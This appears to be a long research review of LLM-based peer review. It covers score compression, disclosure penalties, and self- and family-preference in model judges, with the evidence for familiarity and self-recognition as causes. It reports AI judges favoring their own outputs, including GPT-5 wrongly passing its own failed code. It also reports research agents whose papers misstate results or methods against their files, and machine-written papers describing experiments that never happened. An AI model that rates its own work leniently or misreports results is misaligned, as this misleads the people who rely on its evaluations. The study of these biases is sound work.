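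Splitting the papers by quality makes the numbers smaller still. The same-paper estimate was 0.04 in the lowest band, 0.08 among papers rated 5, −0.09 among those rated 6 and 0.37 in the top band, which contained 29 assisted papers. None of these estimates was significant. The regression, which compares different papers, found significant extra leniency toward assisted papers of about 0.5 points in the middle bands. Leniency toward weak papers doesn't explain this very well, because that leniency was greatest in the lowest band.

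Because the quality measure is noisy, leniency toward weak papers could also show up in the middle band. The papers rated 5 include many weak ones that got a generous reader. Assisted papers were weaker on average, so more of them would have reached this band by luck.

Human reviewers may be the biased ones. The table's 0.38 is also the difference between two gaps: human reviews rated assisted papers 0.97 points below unassisted ones, and assisted reviews rated them 0.59 below. If people mark papers down because the prose sounds like ChatGPT, an assisted review that didn't do so would seem lenient by comparison. Their low ratings would also make assisted papers appear weaker than they are, since Sharma and colleagues used a human rating to measure quality.

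In their data, human reviewers rated assisted papers about a point lower than unassisted ones in the lowest quality band but no lower in the top band. The gap could reflect either a penalty for machine prose or real weakness in the papers. Experiments on abstracts show little sign of a penalty. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites one from 2026 in which decisions to accept did not depend on whether a model had written the abstract, and another in which machine-learning experts chose the model-edited version most often. However, an abstract may be too short for machine prose to annoy a reader as much as it does in a whole paper.

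More data should soon be available. The NeurIPS organizers ran Pangram's detector on the 969 submissions to their 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The detector found machine-written text in every passage of 273 submissions, or 28.2%. That is a far larger share than Sharma and colleagues had to work with, though it doesn't mean that a model wrote every word of those papers.

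### When the model decides the score

To test a model on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of papers from three 2025 conferences and compared its ratings with human reviewers' ratings. The table shows how far GPT-4o's rating exceeded the human average.

| Papers (scale) | Assisted papers | Unassisted papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all submissions (1–10) | 2.25 | 1.62 | 0.625 (p = 0.0018) |
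| ICLR, accepted (1–10) | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| ICML (1–5) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The 0.625-point difference, more than six times the one found in assisted reviews, may reflect compressed scores rather than favoritism. GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, and scoring in such a narrow range can make a reviewer seem to favor the weaker group by up to the full gap between the groups in human scores. Across the two years of ICLR data, people scored assisted papers 0.97 points below unassisted ones. If the sample was similar, GPT-4o also scored assisted papers lower, but only by about 0.35 points.

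The accepted papers are a better test because people rated the assisted and unassisted ones about equally, which leaves little difference for compression to distort. GPT-4o showed no preference among these papers or among those from NeurIPS and ICML, where the public papers are mostly accepted ones. Each of these samples had only 75 assisted papers, so a preference of 0.2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. An accepted paper with 15% machine text is also very different from one written entirely by a machine, and it would give a reviewer that prefers machine prose less to respond to.

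### Leniency depends on the model and the role

Assisted reviews seem to have some effect on decisions. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) found that ICLR 2024 papers with an assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points for borderline papers. Sharma and colleagues found that assisted reviews matched the conference's decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews. Among papers with a quality rating of 5, 91.6% of the mismatches were recommendations to accept a paper that the conference rejected.

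As an area chair, however, GPT-4o was stricter than the human chairs. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to decide, it accepted 19.1%, while the real chairs had accepted 46.5%. It never accepted a paper that they had rejected. Area chairs who used a model to write up their decisions were slightly more likely to accept than others who saw similar scores. They seem not to have simply adopted the model's verdict, though chairs may also use a model more often when the decision is an easy acceptance.

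Current models differ widely. In October and November 2026, Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two. One of the six was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each rating without writing any text. These are the ratings when each paper stated that its authors had not used AI:

| Reviewer | Average rating | Rated "weak accept" or higher |
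|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

Human reviewers averaged a little over 4 at ICLR 2026, so the two Claude models were about as strict as people, while the others were very lenient. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three recent models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, though they used a narrower range of scores than people did. The OpenAI and Claude models were close to human reviewers on rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones, but rated the best papers, those chosen for talks, lower than the human reviewers did.

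Score compression helps machine-written papers only if the model scores weak papers too generously. A model that scores weak papers strictly and underrates excellent ones would not give weak machine-written papers this advantage. The pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in GPT-4o may therefore not appear in the strictest current reviewers.

### What Pangram found at ICLR 2026

People often cite Emi's analysis for Pangram as evidence that model reviewers score machine-written papers lower than human-written ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, AI reviews gave fully human papers an average score "a whole point higher (out of five)" than fully AI-generated ones.

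Emi's own article does not say this. The lower scores he reports for papers with more machine text are averages over all reviews, only 21% of which were fully generated. If the overall drop was one point, the generated reviews could have shown no drop at all if the others dropped by about 1.3 points. The scale is also wrong. ICLR's ratings ran from 0 to 10, so one point is a tenth of the range, not a fifth. Emi contrasts his result with earlier findings that models prefer their own output, but people wrote most of the reviews in his average, with or without a model's help, so it can't show whether models have that preference. Pangram has published its labels, so anyone could calculate the scores for generated reviews alone.

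Emi also found that reviews with more machine text gave higher scores, but the difference is small enough that many reviewers probably chose the rating themselves or told the model to be critical. Emi concludes instead that they were handing over the judgment as well as the writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares 9,000 generated and 9,000 human reviews from the same conference, all of papers about language models. The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews 4.13. When Baumann and colleagues had two automatic reviewers score 60 of the conference's papers, the one built on GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and the one built on Claude 6.1. If reviewers had simply passed on a model's rating, their scores should have been roughly two or three points above the human average, but they were only 0.3 above it.

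The labels may also be less certain than they seem. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that uses the points a review makes as well as its wording. It classified 5% of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as fully generated and 61% as human reviews refined by a model. Pangram's detector classified 24% as fully generated and 32% as refined. Nobody knows which detector's figures are closer to the truth, but if *Sem-Detect*'s are, most of the reviews that Pangram labels fully generated began with a person's opinion.

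### What each comparison holds fixed

These results conflict much less when compared by what the researchers kept the same.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Result for machine-written or assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Topic | Model scores 0.28 points higher |
| Oh and colleagues | Research problem and type of contribution | Models prefer the human paper in 61.5% and 68.5% of pairs |
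| Sharma and colleagues, regression | Research area | Lower scores, but assisted reviews are 0.376 points kinder than human ones |
| Sharma and colleagues, same paper | The paper | Assisted reviews are 0.096 points kinder than human ones |
| Emi | Nothing | Lower scores from all reviewers together |

When a comparison controls for nothing, the scores reflect the quality of the research and every other difference between the papers. Papers with a lot of machine text are often hasty work, so a reviewer could like their prose and still rate them low. Emi's result is therefore compatible with a bias toward machine writing, a bias against it, or no bias.

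Comparing papers on the same topic removes differences between fields but not differences in research quality. Li and colleagues compared ordinary submissions with papers containing invented results, and Oh and colleagues compared published papers with the output of systems that often do poor work. Each group found the preference that its choice of papers made more likely. The economics papers described earlier fit this pattern, since most of the models rated the generated ones about as highly as papers from the lowest-ranked journals.

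Only the same-paper comparison controls for the quality of the research, and it found the smallest effect. But it compares reviewers who used a model with reviewers who didn't, on papers that a model mostly just helped to write. It is therefore weak evidence of how a model alone would score a fully machine-written paper, which is what *LLM-REVal* tested. A more direct experiment would give a person and a model the same real results, have each write the paper, and compare the scores. The polishing test came closest to this, but its controls were weak.

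### When the paper says that AI wrote it

In all these comparisons, the reviewer had only the text to react to. From 2027, ICLR requires every submission to state how its authors used AI, so a model reviewer may also read that a machine did the work. Leysen and colleagues tested the effect of this statement by changing nothing else in their 150 papers. The statements ranged from no use of AI to AI having done everything. Those in between described help with writing, code or research, or an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper under the authors' supervision. Each reviewer gave two ratings to each version it received, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

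Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to average ratings, which stayed within 0.13 points of the rating with no AI use. But disclosing the use of a research agent significantly lowered ratings from three of the six reviewers. Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its ratings by 0.19 and 0.13 in the same two conditions.

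Every reviewer marked papers down when the statement said that AI had done everything, usually by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Jev took off more than two points. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 when it gave only a rating but 0.51 when it wrote a review first, apparently because discussing the paper made it rely less on the statement. Some of the penalty may be because this statement was the only one reporting AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content.

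Leysen and colleagues tested how the agent penalty could affect decisions by simulating a conference in which one model rated every paper and accepted the top 27.4%. They then added a disclosure of agent use to one accepted paper at a time. Reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 more of every 100 accepted papers than they did when reviewing them again without the disclosure. The effect on the ranking would be smaller if every paper disclosed agent use.

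A reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran unsupervised. Leysen and colleagues answer that doubt should lead to a closer look at the work, but the models lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. This reply is strongest for the agent version, where the authors were said to have reviewed each step. It is weaker for the version in which AI did everything, because nobody had vouched for the results and a paper alone often can't show whether an experiment took place. In *LLM-REVal*, a reviewer would have been right to distrust the machine-written papers for being machine-written, because they reported experiments that never happened.

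A model reviewer may react in opposite ways to machine-written text and to a statement that a machine wrote it. This would give authors who rely on research agents a reason to describe the agent's role vaguely. Of the 160 real statements that Leysen and colleagues read, 24 concerned research that an AI did largely on its own, and most of those said only that it had "assisted".

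## Do models favor their own text over that of other models?

A model reviewer that scores machine-written papers too high may have any of three preferences. It may prefer machine text to human text, whichever model wrote it. It may show family preference, favoring text from related models, such as others from the same developer. Or it may show self-preference, rating its own output higher than impartial judges would. Switching to another developer's model would remove self-preference and family preference, but not a preference for machine text that all models share.

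In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek models to both write and review the machine-written papers, so any of the three explanations could account for the higher scores. But ChatGPT-4o and Gemini also favored the machine-written papers, so a preference for DeepSeek's own text isn't needed to explain the result.

### When a model is right to pick its own answer

Most research on self-preference uses short answers rather than research papers. Two models answer the same question, and one of them then picks the better answer without being told which model wrote each one.

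Suppose the judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs. That is 20 more than expected by chance, but its answers may be better. If impartial judges pick the judge's answers in 60 of the same pairs, quality explains 10 of the extra 20, and self-preference explains the other 10.

Those 10 points are a net figure. For example, the judge might pick its own answer in 52 of the 60 pairs where that answer should have won and in 18 of the 40 where it should have lost, which would be 18 mistakes in its own favor and 8 against. With 100 pairs, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20. With 500 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 6 to 14.

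Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call this difference the DBG score, after the biased judge and the "gold" judges it compares:

DBG score = (how often the judge prefers its own answer) − (how often the gold judges prefer that answer)

Their gold verdict combined the choices of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 questions from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, translation and truthfulness. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, because models often favor the first one.

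Without the correction, Qwen2.5-72B would appear to favor its own answers, which it chose over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs. But the gold judges chose Qwen's answers in 54.5% of pairs, so Qwen slightly underrated them.

The gold judges are imperfect too. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74 times, and they gave one of the models a win rate of 66% while the annotators gave it 63%. A DBG score of two or three points could therefore come from the gold judges' own errors.

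*Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores of the same answers to adjust statistically for quality. In this kind of adjustment, the judge's score depends on the human score, how generous the judge usually is, and a bonus for answers the judge wrote itself, which is the measure of self-preference. Without the human scores, a judge would appear biased whenever the other models wrote worse answers.

### Mistakes that look like self-preference

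A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also seem to favor itself if its own answers are bad. Suppose impartial judges pick a model's answers in 5% of pairs. If that model judges the same pairs by guessing at random, it picks its own answers in 50% and gets a DBG score of 45 points.

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded in *Beyond the Surface* that larger models have less self-preference. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points on DBG, their measure of self-preference, while the 14-billion version scored 2.1. The smaller model's score is the largest effect in the paper, and guessing probably explains it.

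Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the same study's data to check for guessing. In pairs where the judge's own answer was inferior, they replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, its mistakes reflect poor judgment rather than self-preference. In the example above, the judge wrongly picked its own answer in 18 of 40 pairs (45%). If it also picked the replacement in 14 of 40 (35%), only four of the 18 mistakes would be due to self-preference.

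The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models on general instructions.

| Parameters | Picks its own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

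The smallest models picked the inferior answer about half the time, whoever wrote it. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favored their own answers. Self-preference therefore rises with model size in these data, although the uncorrected figures fall.

One objection is that losing answers vary in quality. If the judge is a strong model, its losing answers may be better than the losing answers that replaced them, which would give it a good reason to pick its own. Roytburg and colleagues found that the replacement models had overall win rates similar to the judge's (a correlation of 0.85), which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for individual answers.

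Across the four earlier experiments they reproduced, judges' tendency to pick other models' inferior answers too accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Their starting figure was the rate at which a judge picks its own inferior answer, which includes all its ordinary mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of a DBG score is an artifact. Still, about half the results lost statistical significance once these mistakes were accounted for, and some reversed. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and other models' 67% of the time.

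Tasks with checkable answers don't need gold judges. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions with those of seven other models. When only one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because, when only one answer was right, it was usually Qwen's.

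That 86% includes cases in which the model would have accepted a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using the judge's probabilities, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong mathematics answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34%. This 20-point difference is based on only 20 wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, the difference was 19 points, based on 50 wrong answers.

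### Comparing answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a judge has no legitimate reason to keep picking its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026). Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of ten. The study treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

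Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. Yang, Hu and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model picked a designated answer when both came from other models:

self-preference = (rate of picking its own answer) − (rate of picking a designated answer by another model)

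LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. It picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. *UDA* (2025) also found that some models rate their own answers higher than other judges do, while others rate them lower.

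Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of judgment, choosing the clearly better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four favored other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Answer quality did not predict a model's group.

The answers labeled equal may still have differed in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defined equality, so a model that usually writes better answers could still have written the better one in many of these pairs. Three experts who sorted deliberately difficult cases agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 79.8% of the time, which is good but doesn't rule out this problem.

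The baseline is also weaker than it appears. When a judge compares two other models' answers, either could be the designated one, so the baseline mainly measures how often the judge makes the same choice in both orders. It doesn't correct for preferences that all judges share. If every judge liked LongCat's formatting, LongCat would still appear to favor itself. To rule this out, the study would need to report how other judges chose on those same pairs.

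Yang, Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy on four models with high scores. The judge compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of the five comparisons won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%. If the average weights the models equally, the drop for the other three averaged only about 19%.

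### Preference for related models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference separately from self-preference. A judge from each of four families of open models from 2024 compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No model judged its own answers. With 194 questions, this produced 9,312 judgments.

To test whether judges favor their own family of models, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Measuring how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others would be misleading, because the Qwen models wrote the best answers and the Yi models the worst. That measure makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge unbiased.

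| Family | Win rate under its own judge | Average win rate under the other three judges | Family preference, in points (95% interval) | Judge's own family minus the others, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | 5.8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | −0.4 |

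All four families did better under their own judge, by an average of 6.7 points. This somewhat overstates how much each judge favors its own family, because the other judges also favor theirs. If every judge shifted 5 points to its own family, the average difference would be 6.7.

Human ratings are some evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and adjusting for their verdicts did not reduce the family preference. However, the model judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but may also hide some real family preference. Part of the family preference was also associated with how predictable an answer was to the judge.

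Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found a preference within the Qwen family in nine of 12 pairings. Zubeldia and colleagues had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models judge AI-written reviews of real papers and found no significant sign that the OpenAI judge favored reviews by GPT-5.5. Their test could not detect a preference that all three judges shared.

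### Reasoning and task

Reasoning before giving a verdict has no consistent effect on self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, especially in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal the mistake. But when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for ordinary mistakes, results varied, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested reasoning as a remedy and found that it sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

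Models trained to reason at length don't differ consistently from ordinary ones either. In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of 2.6 points, while two reasoning models built on the same base scored 4.8 and 0.6. The model that scored 0.6 had little room to overrate itself, because the gold judges already preferred its answers in 92.4% of pairs.

Self-preference varies by task, but how subjective a task is does not fully explain the variation. After Roytburg and colleagues' correction, the effect nearly disappeared in mathematics for most models but remained at about 3 to 8 points in translation and 9 to 12 points on questions about truthfulness. On multiple-choice questions, which have definite answers, three of the larger models still favored their own wrong answers by 17 to 23 points.

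Yang, Hu and colleagues report stronger self-preference in explanations than in creative writing, but their figures conflict. For one Qwen model, two tables give 0.86 and 0.34 for the same writing tasks, and neither is consistent with the model's overall score of 0.12.

### Do these results apply to whole papers?

A reviewer normally scores one paper at a time, so it can't favor whichever comes first. It also has far more evidence about quality than a judge comparing two short answers. But a model that reviews its own paper may miss flaws it also missed while writing, much as judges in the mathematics tests accepted their own wrong answers.

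Self-preference may also depend on whether the reviewer is told that the work is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models rate selections instead of generated text, to keep writing style from affecting the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told whose selection they were rating. Scores rose when a selection was labeled as the judge's own, even if the label was false. An automated research system that tells a model to review "your paper" might therefore create a bias that anonymous review would avoid.

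Separating self-preference from quality in papers requires several writing models and several reviewing models. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) used one automatic reviewer to score papers by many models, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six reviewers papers that one model had rewritten, so neither design can separate the two. Comparing reviewers' raw averages doesn't work either, because some reviewers are much stricter than others. At the conference for AI-written papers described in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 4.23.

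*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the required design. Three AI agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each carried out and wrote up 39 research projects. They used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI respectively. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers, with access to the code and results, and scored them from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
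|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that differences in strictness matter more than self-preference, but readers can use the table to separate the two. The agents gave their own papers 4.5 points on average and each other's papers 4.0. Both averages weight each agent equally as author and as reviewer, so differences in overall strictness or paper quality can't produce the gap. A rough calculation puts the gap's 95% interval at 0.2 to 0.8 points.

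Nearly all of the gap comes from Codex. Codex scored its own papers 1.0 point above Claude Code's, while Kimi Code scored Codex's papers 0.5 points below Claude Code's and Claude Code scored them 0.6 below its own. Codex gave its own papers about 3.9, compared with about 2.5 expected based only on the scores agents gave each other's papers. By the same calculation, Claude Code scored its own papers only about 0.2 points higher than expected, and Kimi Code scored its own almost exactly as expected.

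Codex may have preferred its own papers because their reporting was more accurate. Human inspectors found that the reported results or methods didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex scored its own papers highest and Kimi Code's lowest, so it may give more weight to accurate reporting, both when it writes and when it reviews.

The agents had also revised their papers in response to their own reviews, which could have tailored each paper to the preferences of the agent that wrote it. But this probably doesn't fully explain the self-preference, because Kimi Code showed none afterward, even though its scores for its own papers rose about as much during revision as Codex's did.

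### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would extend the earlier proposal to have a person and a model write up the same real results. Two models from each of three developers would write up each study, and a person would write a seventh version. No model would revise its paper using its own reviews, and people would check that all seven versions reported the same findings. The six models and a group of human reviewers would then score every version without knowing who wrote it.

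To measure self-preference, the experimenter would calculate how much higher a model scores its own version than the version by its developer's other model, then subtract the same difference in unrelated reviewers' scores. For family preference, the experimenter would compare the scores for a related model's version and an unrelated model's. Detecting a general preference for machine text would require the human scores, because all the models might share that preference.

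The number of studies needed to detect self-preference depends on how much a reviewer's scores vary from run to run. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each estimate of self-preference combines four scores, because two reviewers each score two versions. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point self-preference would need about 200 studies if the reviewers were as consistent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1,200 if they were as noisy as Gemini. Comparing against more reviewers would reduce these numbers, and real differences in how a model responds to each paper would increase them.

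With 200 studies, the experiment would need 8,400 model reviews, well under half the number AAAI generated in a day. Most of the cost would be paying people to write, check and review the papers.

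## Why would a model prefer familiar text or its own?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a model might overrate its own text, and a remedy that removes one may leave the others in place. The model may favor text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable (familiarity). It may recognize its own text and favor it for that reason (self-recognition). The same training may shape how it writes and how it judges, so that its answers have the qualities it rewards (shared standards). It may also overlook mistakes that it would make itself (shared errors).

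All four could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | A judge favors predictable text whoever wrote it, and self-preference disappears among equally predictable texts |
| Self-recognition | Self-preference is stronger where the judge recognizes its text, and information about authorship changes the scores |
| Shared standards | Models trained on the same data show less self-preference when compared with each other |
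| Shared errors | A judge is too lenient about mistakes it would make, whoever made them |

Self-preference is also weaker than early studies suggested. Roytburg and colleagues showed that much of it in those studies came from judges that couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

### Familiar text and perplexity

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a finished text, researchers can also read off how probable the model found each token. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens:

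perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i based on the tokens before it. Suppose a phrase has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is 2.83, which means each prediction was, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among just under three equally likely tokens. If an unusual word with a probability of 0.01 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 6.32. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it mostly picks tokens to which it gives a high probability.

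Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that familiarity explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

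Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Of the six judges for which perplexities were available, four favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The pattern in those four was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues inferred that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

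The evidence that models favor their own text because it is familiar has gaps. The test left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. One of the four judges that favored familiar text, the early open model oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, which familiarity alone would not predict. The result is also a correlation, so judges might be responding to other qualities of low-perplexity answers, which may be more conventional or better organized.

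*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity explains only part of a related bias in judging across languages. Models chose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most leaned toward English, and familiarity was an obvious explanation because models are trained on far more English than Yoruba.

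For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favored an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved the predictions, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

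These figures may understate the role of familiarity. To measure perplexity, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rework each answer into the judge's usual style, and they warn that this step may have added noise. Such noise would weaken the correlation between perplexity and preference and make language look more important. The judges wrote none of the answers, so the study tests familiarity in general, not self-preference.

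### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized news articles. The researchers then showed each model two summaries and asked either which one it had written or which one was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

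The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, using summaries of 500 articles labeled with the correct author. Both models then identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries rose in proportion. The researchers also trained other versions of the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. When that training happened to change self-recognition, self-preference changed in the same proportion.

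Panickssery and colleagues used training to change how well models recognized their own summaries, then measured the models' preference for those summaries. This is better evidence than a simple correlation. They also checked that the training hadn't improved the summaries, which would have justified a higher rating. But they say that their experiments support a causal link between recognition and preference without fully establishing it. The recognition and quality questions used the same kind of summary pair and the same answer format, "1" or "2". Training a model to pick its own summary on the recognition question may therefore have taught it to pick that summary on the quality question, without recognition affecting its choice.

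The study also had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the self-preference may have been deserved. A later study, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and still found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference. Answer quality is therefore a less likely explanation, but the correlation doesn't show whether recognition causes the preference or the other way around.

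The models were much worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance in that test, and it nearly always classified a summary as not its own, even when it had written it. A whole paper contains more clues than a short summary, but a reviewer also has no second text to compare it with.

### A direct test of length, familiarity and recognition

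In April 2026, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested these explanations on the same outputs in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models did coding tasks, followed detailed instructions and answered medical questions. Each model then judged all the outputs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program would pass a particular test. Software could determine the correct verdicts for coding and instructions, while for medicine the researchers used the majority vote of five models.

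They measured self-preference as a ratio:

ratio = (how often the judge passes its own output on criteria it failed) / (how often it does so for unrelated models' output)

The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed code divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' failed code, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 128 of the 337 tests it had failed (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code, which gives a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 29.7% for its own code and 16.6% for other models', a ratio of 1.8. The ratio can be very large for a judge that rarely makes mistakes on other models' code, because it divides by that error rate.

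Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratio for subsets of the outputs. The perplexity and recognition figures come from the nine open models, and the length figures from all 12.

| Subset of outputs | Coding | Medical questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Own output, recognized | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Own output, not recognized | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
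| Shortest quarter of own output | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Longest quarter of own output | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

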